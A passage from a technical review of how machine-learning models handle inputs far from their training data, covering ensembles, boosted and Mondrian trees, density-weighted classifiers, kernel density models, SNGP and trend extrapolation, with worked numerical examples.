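The number of networks matters most. A Gaussian gives some probability to every possible set of weights, including those that predict the other class, and this keeps confidence below 1. A small sample can contain no networks that predict the other class. In the running example, 76% of plausible networks predict the first class, so five random ones all predict the same class about a quarter of the time. With 100 networks, this is extremely unlikely.

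Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such models can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs, which is more than the theorem proves. A constant score would be enough to detect them if it were clearly higher than the scores of familiar inputs, and the theorem doesn't establish how high it is. They acknowledge that the value seems to depend on how much the networks disagree, and suggest the work on Gaussian weights as a possible way forward. In their plots of two interlocking half-moons, the anchored ensemble, whose training keeps its members different, had fewer large regions of constant uncertainty than the ordinary ensemble. This may also be why the anchored ensemble did better on the corrupted intensive-care records.

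The running example nevertheless supports their concern. The model's confidence far from the training data is 0.755, which lies between its confidence at the familiar inputs x = 1 (0.72) and x = 2 (0.77). No confidence threshold can therefore separate the distant inputs from the familiar ones.

### Whether trained ensembles measure the right thing

People often train several networks from different random starting weights and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that this disagreement reflects the training procedure instead. One of its proofs concerns a noiseless linear model with more weights than training examples. Gradient descent adjusts the weights only in directions that the training inputs cover, so each model keeps its random starting weights in all other directions.

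If the starting weights have variance α² and the prior has variance τ², the two variances at an input x are

ensemble: α²·‖Px‖²  exact posterior: τ²·‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x in the directions that the training inputs don't cover. The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)², and α is merely a training setting. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, it is a hundred times too small.

This is a serious objection to taking the size of the disagreement literally. It is a weaker objection to using disagreement for detection, because in this model both variances depend on x in the same way and so rank all inputs identically. The paper also considers a case in which the training objective completely determines the prediction. The disagreement is then smaller than the true epistemic uncertainty, and the ranking may be lost too.

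*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares fifteen methods on image classification. An ordinary ensemble came second at detecting the images that the paper classes as far out-of-distribution, with an AUROC of 0.921, while a network with an independent Gaussian for each weight came thirteenth, with 0.735. Several imperfect but different networks can therefore detect such images better than a more explicitly Bayesian approximation. But pixel values are bounded, so "far" here doesn't mean the limit that the theorems describe.

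*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions. With five networks trained from different random seeds, the correlation between the disagreement in their predictions and the prediction error was 0.678 for situations like those that arise when the system carries out its task. For situations produced by random actions, it was 0.027, so disagreement gave almost no warning of error. Combining disagreement with a score for how close a situation is to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

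The same weakness appears in regression. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (2026) gives a small artificial example in which averaging over sampled weights produced good uncertainty estimates between the training points, but beyond them the uncertainty band did not contain the observations.

### Why boosted trees cannot disagree more

Averaging helps only if the plausible models disagree far from the data. Boosted tree models don't meet this condition well, because each one becomes constant there and the disagreement between them can't keep growing.

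Suppose three boosted classifiers have log-odds of 4, 5 and 6 beyond the last threshold. Their probabilities there are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which average 0.991. The mutual information is only 0.002, however far the input is beyond that threshold.

Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, tested ensembles of ten boosted models with 1,000 trees each. In one version, each model uses different random subsets of the data. In the other, the algorithm adds Gaussian noise to the errors that each tree fits and slightly shrinks the earlier trees at every step. With enough steps, the second version draws models from the true Bayesian posterior under a Gaussian prior on the leaf values. Even an exact posterior over such trees contains only functions that are flat far from the data, so the models' disagreement would be constant there even without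 approximation error.

Malinin and colleagues used an artificial dataset with three classes arranged in spirals and observed that predictions at the edge of the data extended outwards. Mutual information was higher in some outer areas, but also along the borders between classes, because the ten models placed their thresholds slightly differently there.

Missing combinations of categories were much easier to detect. In a second artificial dataset, two features had nine categories each, and the researchers left out a heart-shaped group of the 81 combinations. Disagreement among the ensemble's models perfectly separated the missing combinations from the others. With no data to determine the predictions there, each model could give a different value.

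For tests on real data, the researchers took examples from an unrelated dataset, standardised their numerical values using the mean and variance of the familiar data, and chose their categorical values at random. The AUROC based on disagreement varied widely for the version with different random subsets.

| Task | Datasets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Eight | 0.87 to 0.99 |
| Regression, best two | Energy, naval propulsion | 1.00 |
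| Regression, worst two | Robot arm (Kin8nm), yacht | 0.45 and 0.62 |

These results are much better than the theory might suggest, and they show that disagreement can level off at a value high enough to be useful. But the classification datasets include categorical features, and choosing their values at random creates many unfamiliar combinations like those in the heart. The test therefore covers gaps in the training data as well as distance from it. On the robot-arm data, disagreement did slightly worse than chance.

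The researchers also built a "virtual" ensemble from a single boosted model by keeping its partial sums after every 50 trees in the second half of training. Its members share most of their trees, so their predictions differ much less than those of separate models. On the energy data, the virtual ensemble's AUROC was 0.32, compared with 1.00 for separate models.

Later work confirms that disagreement between boosted models is a less dependable signal than disagreement between networks. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025), epistemic uncertainty was clearly the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs with network ensembles on every dataset, but with boosted trees it was not always the best. The paper suggests that unfamiliar inputs end up in leaves with mixed classes, which raises aleatoric uncertainty. This is plausible,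 but aleatoric uncertainty does not rise for an unfamiliar input that ends up in a leaf with only one class.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) includes a newer method from the CatBoost library among its baselines. The method uses boosting to draw functions approximately from the posterior of a Gaussian process, then takes the variance between them as epistemic uncertainty. Far from the data, it doesn't behave as a Gaussian process usually does, because the functions are still sums of trees.

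### How a Mondrian forest returns to its prior

Unlike ordinary trees, those in the Mondrian forests of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues apply each split only within the smallest box containing the node's training points. An input outside the box can branch off into a new leaf.

The chance of branching off follows from the way the tree grows. Each node waits a random time before it splits. Splits occur at a rate equal to the total length of the box's sides, and their positions are uniformly distributed within the box. The algorithm ignores the training targets when it chooses them. If an input lies outside the box, let η be the total amount by which the sides would have to grow to include it. Splits in this added part would occur at rate η. If the node waits for a time Δ, the chance that at least one occurs there is

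1 − exp(−Δ·η)

In the earlier data, x runs from 1 to 10 and y = 2x. If we rescale x to run from 0 to 1, as the researchers do, the first box has length 1, so its average waiting time is 1. With Δ = 1, the chances of branching off before the first split are as follows.

| x | Rescaled x | η | Chance of branching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 10.5% |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100 | 11 | 10 | 99.995% |

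An input that passes the first node can still branch off later, where smaller boxes make η larger. The final prediction is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each place where the input could have left the path to its leaf.

Under the prior, each node's mean is similar to its parent's, so an input that branches off close to an existing leaf gets a prediction similar to those nearby. If an input branches off at the root, the data barely affect its prediction, which returns to the prior mean with the prior's full variance. Uncertainty grows with distance up to the prior variance, as it does in a Gaussian process whose kernel decays with distance.

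Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the Mondrian forest with a standard random forest and with extremely randomised trees, which choose their thresholds at random, on a problem with two features. All three had similar errors. The random forest's uncertainty stayed low even where there were no training data, while the Mondrian forest's rose smoothly with distance from the data. Extremely randomised trees were less overconfident than the random forest, but their uncertainty rose less smoothly than the Mondrian forest's.

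The researchers trained the forests to predict flight delays on the first 700,000 flights and tested them on the next 100,000. The Mondrian forest's 90% intervals contained 90% of the true delays, compared with 83% for the random forest and 72% for the extremely randomised trees. With five million training flights, the Mondrian forest's coverage fell to 83%, which the researchers attribute to changes in the data over time. Features such as the departure time and the day of the week can't leave their usual range, so this test mostly measures calibration on familiar inputs.

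Better uncertainty should also help Bayesian optimisation. On one standard test function, whose highest value on the grid was −0.398, the Mondrian forest reached −0.400 on average and SMAC, which uses random forests, reached −0.655. On another, with a maximum of 3.322, the Mondrian forest reached 3.247 and SMAC reached 2.977. The comparison isn't entirely fair to random forests, because the two methods also used different rules for choosing the next trial and the SMAC results came from an earlier study.

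Returning to the prior makes a distant prediction more cautious but not necessarily more accurate. If the prior has roughly the mean and spread of all the training responses, the Mondrian forest's prediction for y = 2x falls back towards 11, while the ordinary forest's stays at 19. Far from the data, the Mondrian forest's 90% interval would run from about 1.5 to 20.5. This is much wider than the ordinary forest's band from 16 to 20, but both miss the true value at x = 100, which is 200. The researchers acknowledge that extrapolation needs more complex models in the leaves, and *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* uses Gaussian processes in them.

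## The view that predictions should be weighed by data density

A classifier learns the probability of each label given an input, but not how often such inputs occur. On the density view, this is why classifiers are overconfident far from their training data, and a separate model should estimate how often such inputs occur.

The probability of seeing an input x together with a label y splits into two parts:

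log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Training with cross-entropy fits the probability of a label given an input but ignores how likely the input is. A classifier can therefore be perfect on familiar inputs and still return any probability for an input that never occurs. A density model fits the probability of the inputs themselves, which must total 1 over the whole input space, so giving more to the training examples leaves less for everything else. The intensive-care experiment offers some support for this view, since the two baselines that modelled the patient data did not become more certain about corrupted records.

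### Mixing the classifier's answer with a uniform one

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, suppose that every input comes either from the familiar distribution, i, or from a background distribution, o. The probability of a label is then an average over the two sources, weighted by how probable each source is once x is known. For familiar inputs, the classifier's softmax output supplies the label probabilities, p(y|x, i). Background inputs have nothing to do with the task, so each of the K classes gets a probability of 1/K there. Bayes' rule gives the weights from the two densities, p(x|i) and p(x|o). With λ = p(o)/p(i), the result is

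p(y|x) = [p(y|x, i) · p(x|i) + (λ/K) · p(x|o)] / [p(x|i) + λ · p(x|o)]

This is a weighted average of the classifier's probability for each class and 1/K. The classifier's weight is near 1 where familiar inputs are much denser than background ones, and near 0 where familiar inputs are much less dense. The averaging changes the confidence but never the predicted class, because it adds the same amount to every class.

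In the small example network, suppose a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 describes the familiar inputs, one with the same mean but standard deviation 10 describes the background, and λ is 1.

| x | Network's confidence | Weight on the network | Confidence of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
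| 19 | 0.99995 | Practically 0 | 0.50 |

The network itself is as overconfident as before, but its answer no longer counts.

### Why the background must be wider

Suppose that both Gaussians have the same centre, that their standard deviations are σ for familiar inputs and θ for the background, and that there are d features. At distance r from the centre, the ratio of the familiar density to the background density is

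(θ/σ)^d · exp(−(r²/2)(1/σ² − 1/θ²))

If θ is larger than σ, the ratio falls towards zero with distance from the training data. If θ is smaller, the ratio grows without bound, and the mixture relies completely on the classifier far from the data, where it shouldn't. Meinke and Hein therefore require every background Gaussian to be wider than every familiar one. During training, they keep each background Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one.

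Since the classifier's probability is at most 1, every class probability in the mixture is at most

(1/K) · (1 + ((K − 1)/λ) · ratio)

To keep all of them below (1 + ε)/K, the ratio must be at most ελ/(K − 1). In the example with ε = 0.1, this holds for every input at least 3.05 units from the centre, so confidence is at most 0.55 for every x above 3.55. With many Gaussians in different places, the required distance also depends on how far apart their centres are, but confidence still approaches 1/K in every direction. (The paper's general formula for this distance lacks a factor of √2 in its last term, and the version in the main text also omits λ. The limit is unaffected.)

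### A guarantee for whole neighbourhoods

The same formula gives an upper bound on confidence within a given distance R of an input. Moving up to R from the input changes the distance to any centre by at most R. Dividing the highest familiar density these distances allow by the lowest background density they allow gives an upper bound on the ratio.

Meinke and Hein used this bound to test other methods. They generated 200 images of uniform noise for each dataset and found the largest ball around each image in which their mixture's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K. They then searched each ball for the image on which each of the other methods was most confident, taking 500 steps from each of 50 starting points. The table gives the percentage of noise images for which the search found a confidence above the method's median confidence on familiar test images.

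| Training | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ACET, started from real images | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| ACET, started from uniform noise | 0.0 | 95.5 | 64.5 | 96.5 |
| Density mixture | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The other rows are more informative than the last, where the zeros were certain in advance because the researchers chose the balls to fit their own guarantee. Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to give low confidence on unrelated images, gave low confidence on the noise itself but not on everything near it. The two versions of ACET search for high confidence around different images during training. The version trained around noise failed on three of the four datasets, even though the test also used noise. Meinke and Hein explain that this version was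 trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while the balls in this test have a different shape and overlap little with the region those changes cover.

The densities provide the guarantee, but they added almost nothing on ordinary unfamiliar images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers from SVHN, the AUROC was 0.958 with ordinary training, 0.988 with Outlier Exposure and 0.982 with the mixture. For images from CIFAR-100, the values were 0.873, 0.953 and 0.942. Meinke and Hein trained the mixture on the same collection of unrelated images as Outlier Exposure, and the two training objectives would be nearly the same without the density terms. The improvement over ordinary training therefore probably comes from those images.

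The densities also described some familiar images poorly. The mixture's confidence was below 0.11 on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it evidently treated these ordinary photographs as background.

### Why a more powerful density model may not help

A mixture of 100 Gaussians is a crude model of photographs. Deep generative models describe images far better, but Meinke and Hein rejected them because nobody can directly control the densities these models assign far from the data. Evidence also suggested that these densities are misleading much closer to the data.

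In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes exact densities for images, on CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 for SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical SVHN image had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A rule that rejects low-density inputs would therefore reject images like those the network was trained on before it rejected house numbers.

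The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted upwards, so a few unusual images did not cause this. Two other kinds of generative model behaved in the same way, as did Glow when trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST and tested on handwritten digits. However, a model trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than SVHN images.

Glow converts an image into a set of hidden values. Its log-density is the log-density of those values plus a term for how much the conversion stretches or compresses space. The hidden values of SVHN images were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the stretching term raised the total density of SVHN images above that of CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues then trained a version in which this term is the same for every image, and SVHN images still had the higher density. For such models,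 they attribute this to the location and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

A single Gaussian shows how variance can have this effect. Suppose that familiar inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A typical input then lies about 55 units from the centre, and practically none lies near it. Yet the density peaks at the centre, at about 10⁶⁶⁷ times its value at a typical input. An input whose features are all 0 would therefore be classed as extremely familiar if familiarity were measured by density, although it is unlike anything in the data. Images that vary less than the training images can get high densities for the same reason.

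Meinke and Hein's rule is less exposed to this problem than a plain density threshold because it compares two densities. If an image is simple enough to score highly under any model, both densities rise and part of the effect cancels. But such comparisons can be fragile too. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests scores based on the ratio of two likelihoods, again with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, and varies the brightness of the SVHN images. The AUROC of one version was 0.995 at a fifth of normal brightness, 0.947 at normal brightness and 0.312 at 1.8 times normal. That of another stayed between 0.65 and 0.97.

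These results weaken the broader claim that a density shows whether to trust a classifier. They don't contradict the far-field guarantee, since all these images have pixel values in the ordinary range. A Gaussian mixture behaves predictably far from the data but describes images badly, and the deep models that describe images well are not guaranteed to behave predictably there.

### Replacing the densities with a certified discriminator

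The mixture rule doesn't need the two densities themselves, only p(i|x), the probability that an input is familiar. In their 2021 paper, Meinke and colleagues estimate this directly with a second network, a discriminator that they train to separate familiar images from unrelated ones. If g(x) is its output, then

p(i|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(x)))

Small, deliberately chosen changes to an unfamiliar image could fool an ordinary discriminator. The paper's discriminator has a guaranteed upper limit on its score when each pixel changes by no more than a set amount, such as 0.01. To compute this limit, an algorithm finds the lowest and highest values that each unit in the first layer could take, uses them to compute limits for the next layer, and continues to the output. Training keeps this upper limit low for each unrelated image, rather than only the score of the unchanged image.

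The bound carries over to the full classifier. Its confidence anywhere in the neighbourhood is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · (the highest possible p(i|x))

With ten classes and a highest p(i|x) of 0.2, confidence can't exceed 0.28, whatever the classifier does.

The discriminator is also a ReLU network, so its output g could increase far from the data. To prevent this, Meinke and colleagues force all its output weights to be negative. The last hidden layer's values can't be negative, so if any of them grows as an input moves away from the data, g falls towards minus infinity, p(i|x) falls towards 0, and confidence approaches 1/K.

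The guarantee requires at least one of those hidden values to keep growing. Suppose the discriminator has the hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1), output weights of −0.5 and a constant of 4. At x = 2, p(i|x) is 0.92, and at x = 19 it is below one in a million. But for negative x, both units are off and g is 4, so p(i|x) is 0.98 even at x = −1,000,000. This is the worst possible failure, because any active unit would lower p(i|x), which makes 0.98 the highest value this discriminator can produce. The condition did hold, though, in every case the researchers checked.

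Their training treats familiar and unrelated images as equally common, which makes the discriminator very conservative about classifying images as familiar. To correct this, they add a constant to g before training the main classifier. For CIFAR-10 the constant is 3, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by about 20. In the example above, this would raise the highest p(i|x) from 0.2 to 0.83 and the bound on confidence from 0.28 to 0.85.

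The results reflect this compromise. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and SVHN images, the AUROC was 0.98 without any manipulation. No manipulation within the 0.01 limit could reduce it below 0.53, and the strongest attacks tested reduced it to 0.54. The same kind of attack reduced the AUROC of ordinary training and Outlier Exposure to practically 0. A guaranteed 0.53 is barely better than chance, but a real improvement on a ranking that an attacker can completely reverse.

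The discriminator alone had an AUROC of only 0.73 on unaltered SVHN images. The main classifier, which is also trained on unrelated images, is responsible for most of the detection of ordinary unfamiliar inputs, and the discriminator limits how much detection worsens when someone manipulates them. Both depend on a suitable collection of unrelated images. Such collections exist for photographs, but it is much less clear what would be suitable for hospital records.

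### Densities built from a model's own regions

Dey and colleagues take a trained forest or ReLU network and build a density from the regions it has already made, without needing unrelated examples. The resulting models are the kernel density forest (KDF) and the kernel density network (KDN).

The first step is to find the regions that contain training examples. There can't be more of these occupied regions than there are examples, however many regions the model has. In a scaling test with 10,000 examples, the number of occupied regions approached 10,000 as the network grew, so almost every example ended up in a region of its own.

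One example gives little information about the balance of classes in a region, so the estimate for each region also uses examples from similar regions. For a forest, the similarity of two inputs is the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. If they share a leaf in 450 of 500 trees, the similarity is 0.9. For a network, it is the share of paths from input to output along which every unit is in the same on-off state for both inputs. If 3 of 4 units in one layer and 2 of 4 in the next are in the same state for both inputs, the share is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. One minus the similarity is a proper mathematical distance, which the researchers call geodesic.

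When the algorithm describes region r, an example from region s counts with weight

w_rs = (similarity of r and s)^(γ · log n)

where n is the number of training examples, and the researchers choose γ by its performance on held-out data. With γ = 1 and n = 10,000, a similarity of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.38 and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.002. The exponent grows with n, so with enough data each region relies on its own examples alone. From the weighted examples, the algorithm estimates a Gaussian for the region, G_r, and a weighted count for each class.

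To classify a new input x, the model finds the most similar occupied region r. The estimated density of class y is

f_y(x) = (ñ_ry / ñ_y) · G_r(x) + b / log n

where ñ_ry is the weighted count of class y in the region, ñ_y is the total for that class, and b is a small positive number. Bayes' rule then combines these densities with the class priors P_y:

probability of y = f_y(x) · P_y / Σ f_k(x) · P_k, where the sum runs over all classes k

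### The constant does the work

The probabilities return to the priors because the constant b/log n remains after the Gaussian fades. Once the Gaussian is much smaller than the constant, the class densities are all nearly equal, so the priors determine the probabilities. Both classes use the same Gaussian, so without the constant, G_r(x) would appear in every term of Bayes' rule and cancel. The probabilities would then be the same throughout the region, at any distance, as in the leaf of an ordinary tree.

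Suppose two classes are equally common, their densities at the centre of a region are 0.30 and 0.03, and the constant is 0.001.

| Distance from the centre, in standard deviations | Confidence with the constant | Confidence without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Dey and colleagues prove that the probabilities approach the class priors in every direction as the distance to the nearest training example grows, provided that the Gaussians' widths are bounded and above zero. The Gaussians fade with distance, as in a radial-basis-function network, but here the probabilities approach the priors without any further correction.

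The proof doesn't specify how far is far enough, and the researchers argue that no specific distance could be guaranteed for every training distribution. In practice the distance depends on the size of the constant, which has no natural scale. A density is a probability per unit of volume, so if ten features are measured in units a tenth as large, every density falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ while the constant stays the same. Standardising the features removes the dependence on units, but the number of features still matters. With 100 features, a typical example from a Gaussian lies about ten standard deviations from its centre, where the density is 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak. The constant must be much smaller than the density there, or the model will return the prior for familiar inputs.

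Dey and colleagues discuss a related objection, that in high dimensions most of a Gaussian's probability lies in a thin shell away from the centre. They reply that their method evaluates the density at a single point, so the volume of the shell is irrelevant. This is a fair answer for the ordering of points, since a more distant point still has a lower density, but it leaves open how to choose a constant to compare that density with.

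### Prior or uniform

Far from the training data, Meinke and Hein's mixture returns a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, while a kernel density model returns the class priors. These are the same when the classes are equally common. In the intensive-care example, the mixture and a radial-basis-function network would both return a 50% chance of survival for a patient far from the training data, while a kernel density forest would return 87%.

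Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, derive the uniform prediction from a worst-case argument. They assume nothing about the true labels outside the training distribution and choose the prediction there that minimizes the largest possible expected loss. This prediction is uniform for the Brier score (the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome) and for a broad family of similar losses. The best overall prediction then has the same form as Meinke and Hein's mixture.

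With two outcomes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 0.5 whether the patient survives or dies. Predicting the prior, 87% survival, has a loss of 0.03 if the patient survives and 1.51 if the patient dies. If unfamiliar patients die as often as familiar ones, the prior's average loss is 0.23, well below 0.5. The prior remains the better prediction if fewer than about 31% of the unfamiliar patients die. The choice depends on whether the class shares still hold for unfamiliar inputs, which the training data can't establish.

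Liu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the worst case may be too pessimistic. A classifier trained on trucks, but not on pickup trucks, should arguably lean towards "truck" when shown a pickup. A uniform prediction doesn't account for such resemblances, and neither does predicting the prior.

### Simulations and spheres

Dey and colleagues first tested their models on six artificial two-class problems. For those with two features, they drew 10,000 training examples, half from each class, from patterns such as spirals and circles within a square. They measured average confidence on points at increasing distances from the centre. Farther out, the confidence of both kernel density models approached the prior of 0.5. On familiar inputs, their accuracy stayed close to that of the original forest and network.

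The researchers also used a problem called Trunk, in which they increased the number of features. Its two classes are Gaussians with variance 1 in every feature, centred at μ and −μ, where the i-th entry of μ is 1/√i. They measured confidence on random points at distance 20 from the origin, and counted values near 0.5 as better. As the number of features grew, models that chose the nearest region by the geodesic distance did better than those that used straight-line distance.

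In this problem, however, the log-odds of the class centred at μ are exactly 2μ·x, so their magnitude keeps growing with distance in almost every direction. With two features and a distance of 20, the true probability of the likelier class is above 99% in about 94% of directions. A model that returned the prior of 0.5 would be badly wrong there, and one that continued the linear trend would be right. The test shows that the method does what its designers intended, but also that returning the prior, a policy for inputs about which nothing is known, can give the wrong answer.

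For real data, the researchers used 45 tabular datasets from OpenML-CC18, a standard collection, excluding any with categorical features or missing values. They divided each dataset by the length of its longest example, so that every example lay within distance 1 of the origin. They then drew 1,000 random points from each of several spheres with radii from 1 to 5 to serve as unfamiliar inputs, and compared each method's OOD calibration error (OCE) with that of the original model.

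Both kernel density models greatly reduced this error. The tabular experiments compared them with isotonic and sigmoid regression, which adjust a model's outputs after training to match the observed frequencies on held-out familiar data. These adjustments don't use distance from the training data, and they failed completely on the spheres. The experiments left out methods designed for unfamiliar inputs, such as ACET and Outlier Exposure, because the available versions were made for images. The results therefore show that the method works on many real tabular datasets, for forests as well as networks, but not that it works better than those methods.

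The test is also fairly easy. In a space with many dimensions, a random point on a sphere is nearly at right angles to any given training example, so even a point at radius 1 is usually at least 1 unit from every training example. OCE also treats the prior as the correct answer, and the method approaches the prior by construction.

### On images, distance is measured between embeddings

Comparing pixels is a poor way to measure the distance between images, because shifting a digit changes its pixels but not which digit it is. For photographs, Dey and colleagues therefore use a vision transformer, which converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. They start with a transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tune it on the familiar dataset. In the original classifier, a few fully connected layers turn the embedding into class scores. The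 kernel density network replaces only these layers. The table compares its OCE with those of the original classifier and Outlier Exposure.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Original | Outlier Exposure | KDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
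| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The fall from 0.87 to 0.01 means that the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier on house numbers dropped from 0.97 to 0.11, against a prior of 0.10. This is the best result in the table. Elsewhere KDN is clearly better than the original classifier, but for networks trained on SVHN it has little or no advantage over Outlier Exposure. On images of random noise, ACET did better than KDN when the training data were CIFAR-10 (0.01 against 0.03) or SVHN (0.03 against 0.12), which fits ACET's training on altered unfamiliar images.

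In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a convolutional network to distinguish circles from rectangles, then gradually changed the test images by varying the brightness, blending a circle with a rectangle, or stretching a circle into an ellipse. The original network stayed overconfident throughout, while KDN became less confident as the images became less like the training images. This is evidence about moderate shifts, which the proof does not cover.

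The guarantee applies to embeddings. If an embedding lies far enough from all the training embeddings, confidence approaches the prior, but a strange image is not guaranteed to have a distant embedding. Because vision transformers contain layer normalisation, multiplying all the pixels by 1,000 may hardly change the embedding. An unfamiliar image can also have an embedding close to the training embeddings if the transformer doesn't encode whatever makes the image unfamiliar. For tabular data, the method works on the inputs themselves, so the guarantee applies to them directly.

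### Making the hidden layers preserve distance

Liu and colleagues address this weakness in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. If a network maps clearly different inputs to almost the same hidden values, a problem called feature collapse, no output layer can recover the distance between them. Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), therefore combines hidden layers that limit this collapse with an output layer whose uncertainty depends on distance.

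Spectral normalisation limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input. SNGP applies it to residual blocks, which return their input x plus a correction c(x). If the correction changes by at most a fraction α of any change in the input, two inputs at distance r produce outputs between (1 − α)r and (1 + α)r apart. Different inputs therefore give different outputs as long as α is below 1.

The output layer approximates a Gaussian process. As *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) sets it out, the layer turns the last hidden values h(x) into a list of cosines, φ(x) = cos(Wh(x) + b), with random W and b that stay fixed. Each logit is then Gaussian, with a learned weighted sum of the cosines as its mean and

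variance = φ(x)ᵀ(ΨᵀΨ + I)⁻¹φ(x)

where each row of Ψ is φ for one training input. If φ(x) has length 1 and 99 training inputs share it exactly, the variance is 0.01. If φ(x) is at right angles to φ for every training input, the variance is 1. This resembles the last-layer Laplace approximation, except that cosines stay between −1 and 1, so neither the mean nor the variance can grow without limit.

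Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together on two interlocking half-moons of points. With spectral normalisation alone, the network remained highly confident far from the data. With the Gaussian-process layer alone, collapsed features still led to high confidence in some unfamiliar areas, especially near a group of unfamiliar points. Only the network with both changes had low confidence away from the training data.

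The 2020 paper reports that on larger tasks, SNGP came close to an ensemble of networks in calibration and in detecting unfamiliar inputs. The tasks were classifying photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and classifying users' requests to a conversational system. SNGP needed only one network and took about as long per prediction as an ordinary network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still ranks it among the strongest single-model methods. The survey adds that SNGP doesn't capture the uncertainty between very different sets of weights that fit the data equally well, which ensembles capture well. The two approaches can be combined, and Liu and colleagues found that they complement each other.

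SNGP's distance guarantee is weaker in practice than in principle. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, lists a spectral-norm limit of 6.0 for its SNGP models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A limit above 1 still restricts stretching, but it allows a correction to cancel the input, so it no longer rules out collapse. The library also approximates the Gaussian process with 1,024 random cosines. With an exact Gaussian process, the similarity between a distant input and a training input would shrink to zero, but the approximation typically leaves a random remainder of about 3% at any distance. The logits therefore settle only near their prior values.

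A network that preserves distance must also preserve the right kind of distance. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) notes that straight-line distance between high-dimensional inputs may not be meaningful, and that it makes sense for a network to map its inputs into a space where distances are more relevant to the task. The more freedom the network has to do this, the less distances in the new space reveal about the original inputs. A layer that preserved pixel distances perfectly would make a shifted digit seem unfamiliar, but a layer that ignored them could map a corrupted image onto a familiar one.

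## The view that the model should learn how to continue the trend

Most of the remedies so far make a model return to a default answer far from its data. This suits a user who can reject an input or pass it to a human, but not one who needs a number for a case outside the data, such as next year's harvest. In the earlier example of ten points from y = 2x, a model that returns to the average predicts 11 at x = 100, where the true value is 200, and a wide interval doesn't make that a useful forecast.

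*Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) describes a need for extrapolation in medicine and policy. How much a treatment helps a group of people is the difference between how they would do with it and without it. If everyone in the group received the treatment, the estimate of how they would have done without it must come from people outside the group.

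On this view, the model should continue the pattern it found in the data. The proposals differ in where the pattern comes from and how far beyond the training data the model should follow it.

### A line first, then a forest

The regression-enhanced random forest of Zhang and colleagues divides the work between two models. It first fits a Lasso, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero and sets some of them to exactly zero. The method then trains a random forest on the residuals, the differences between the true responses and the Lasso's predictions. The final prediction is the sum of the two:

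prediction at x = x·β + forest(x)

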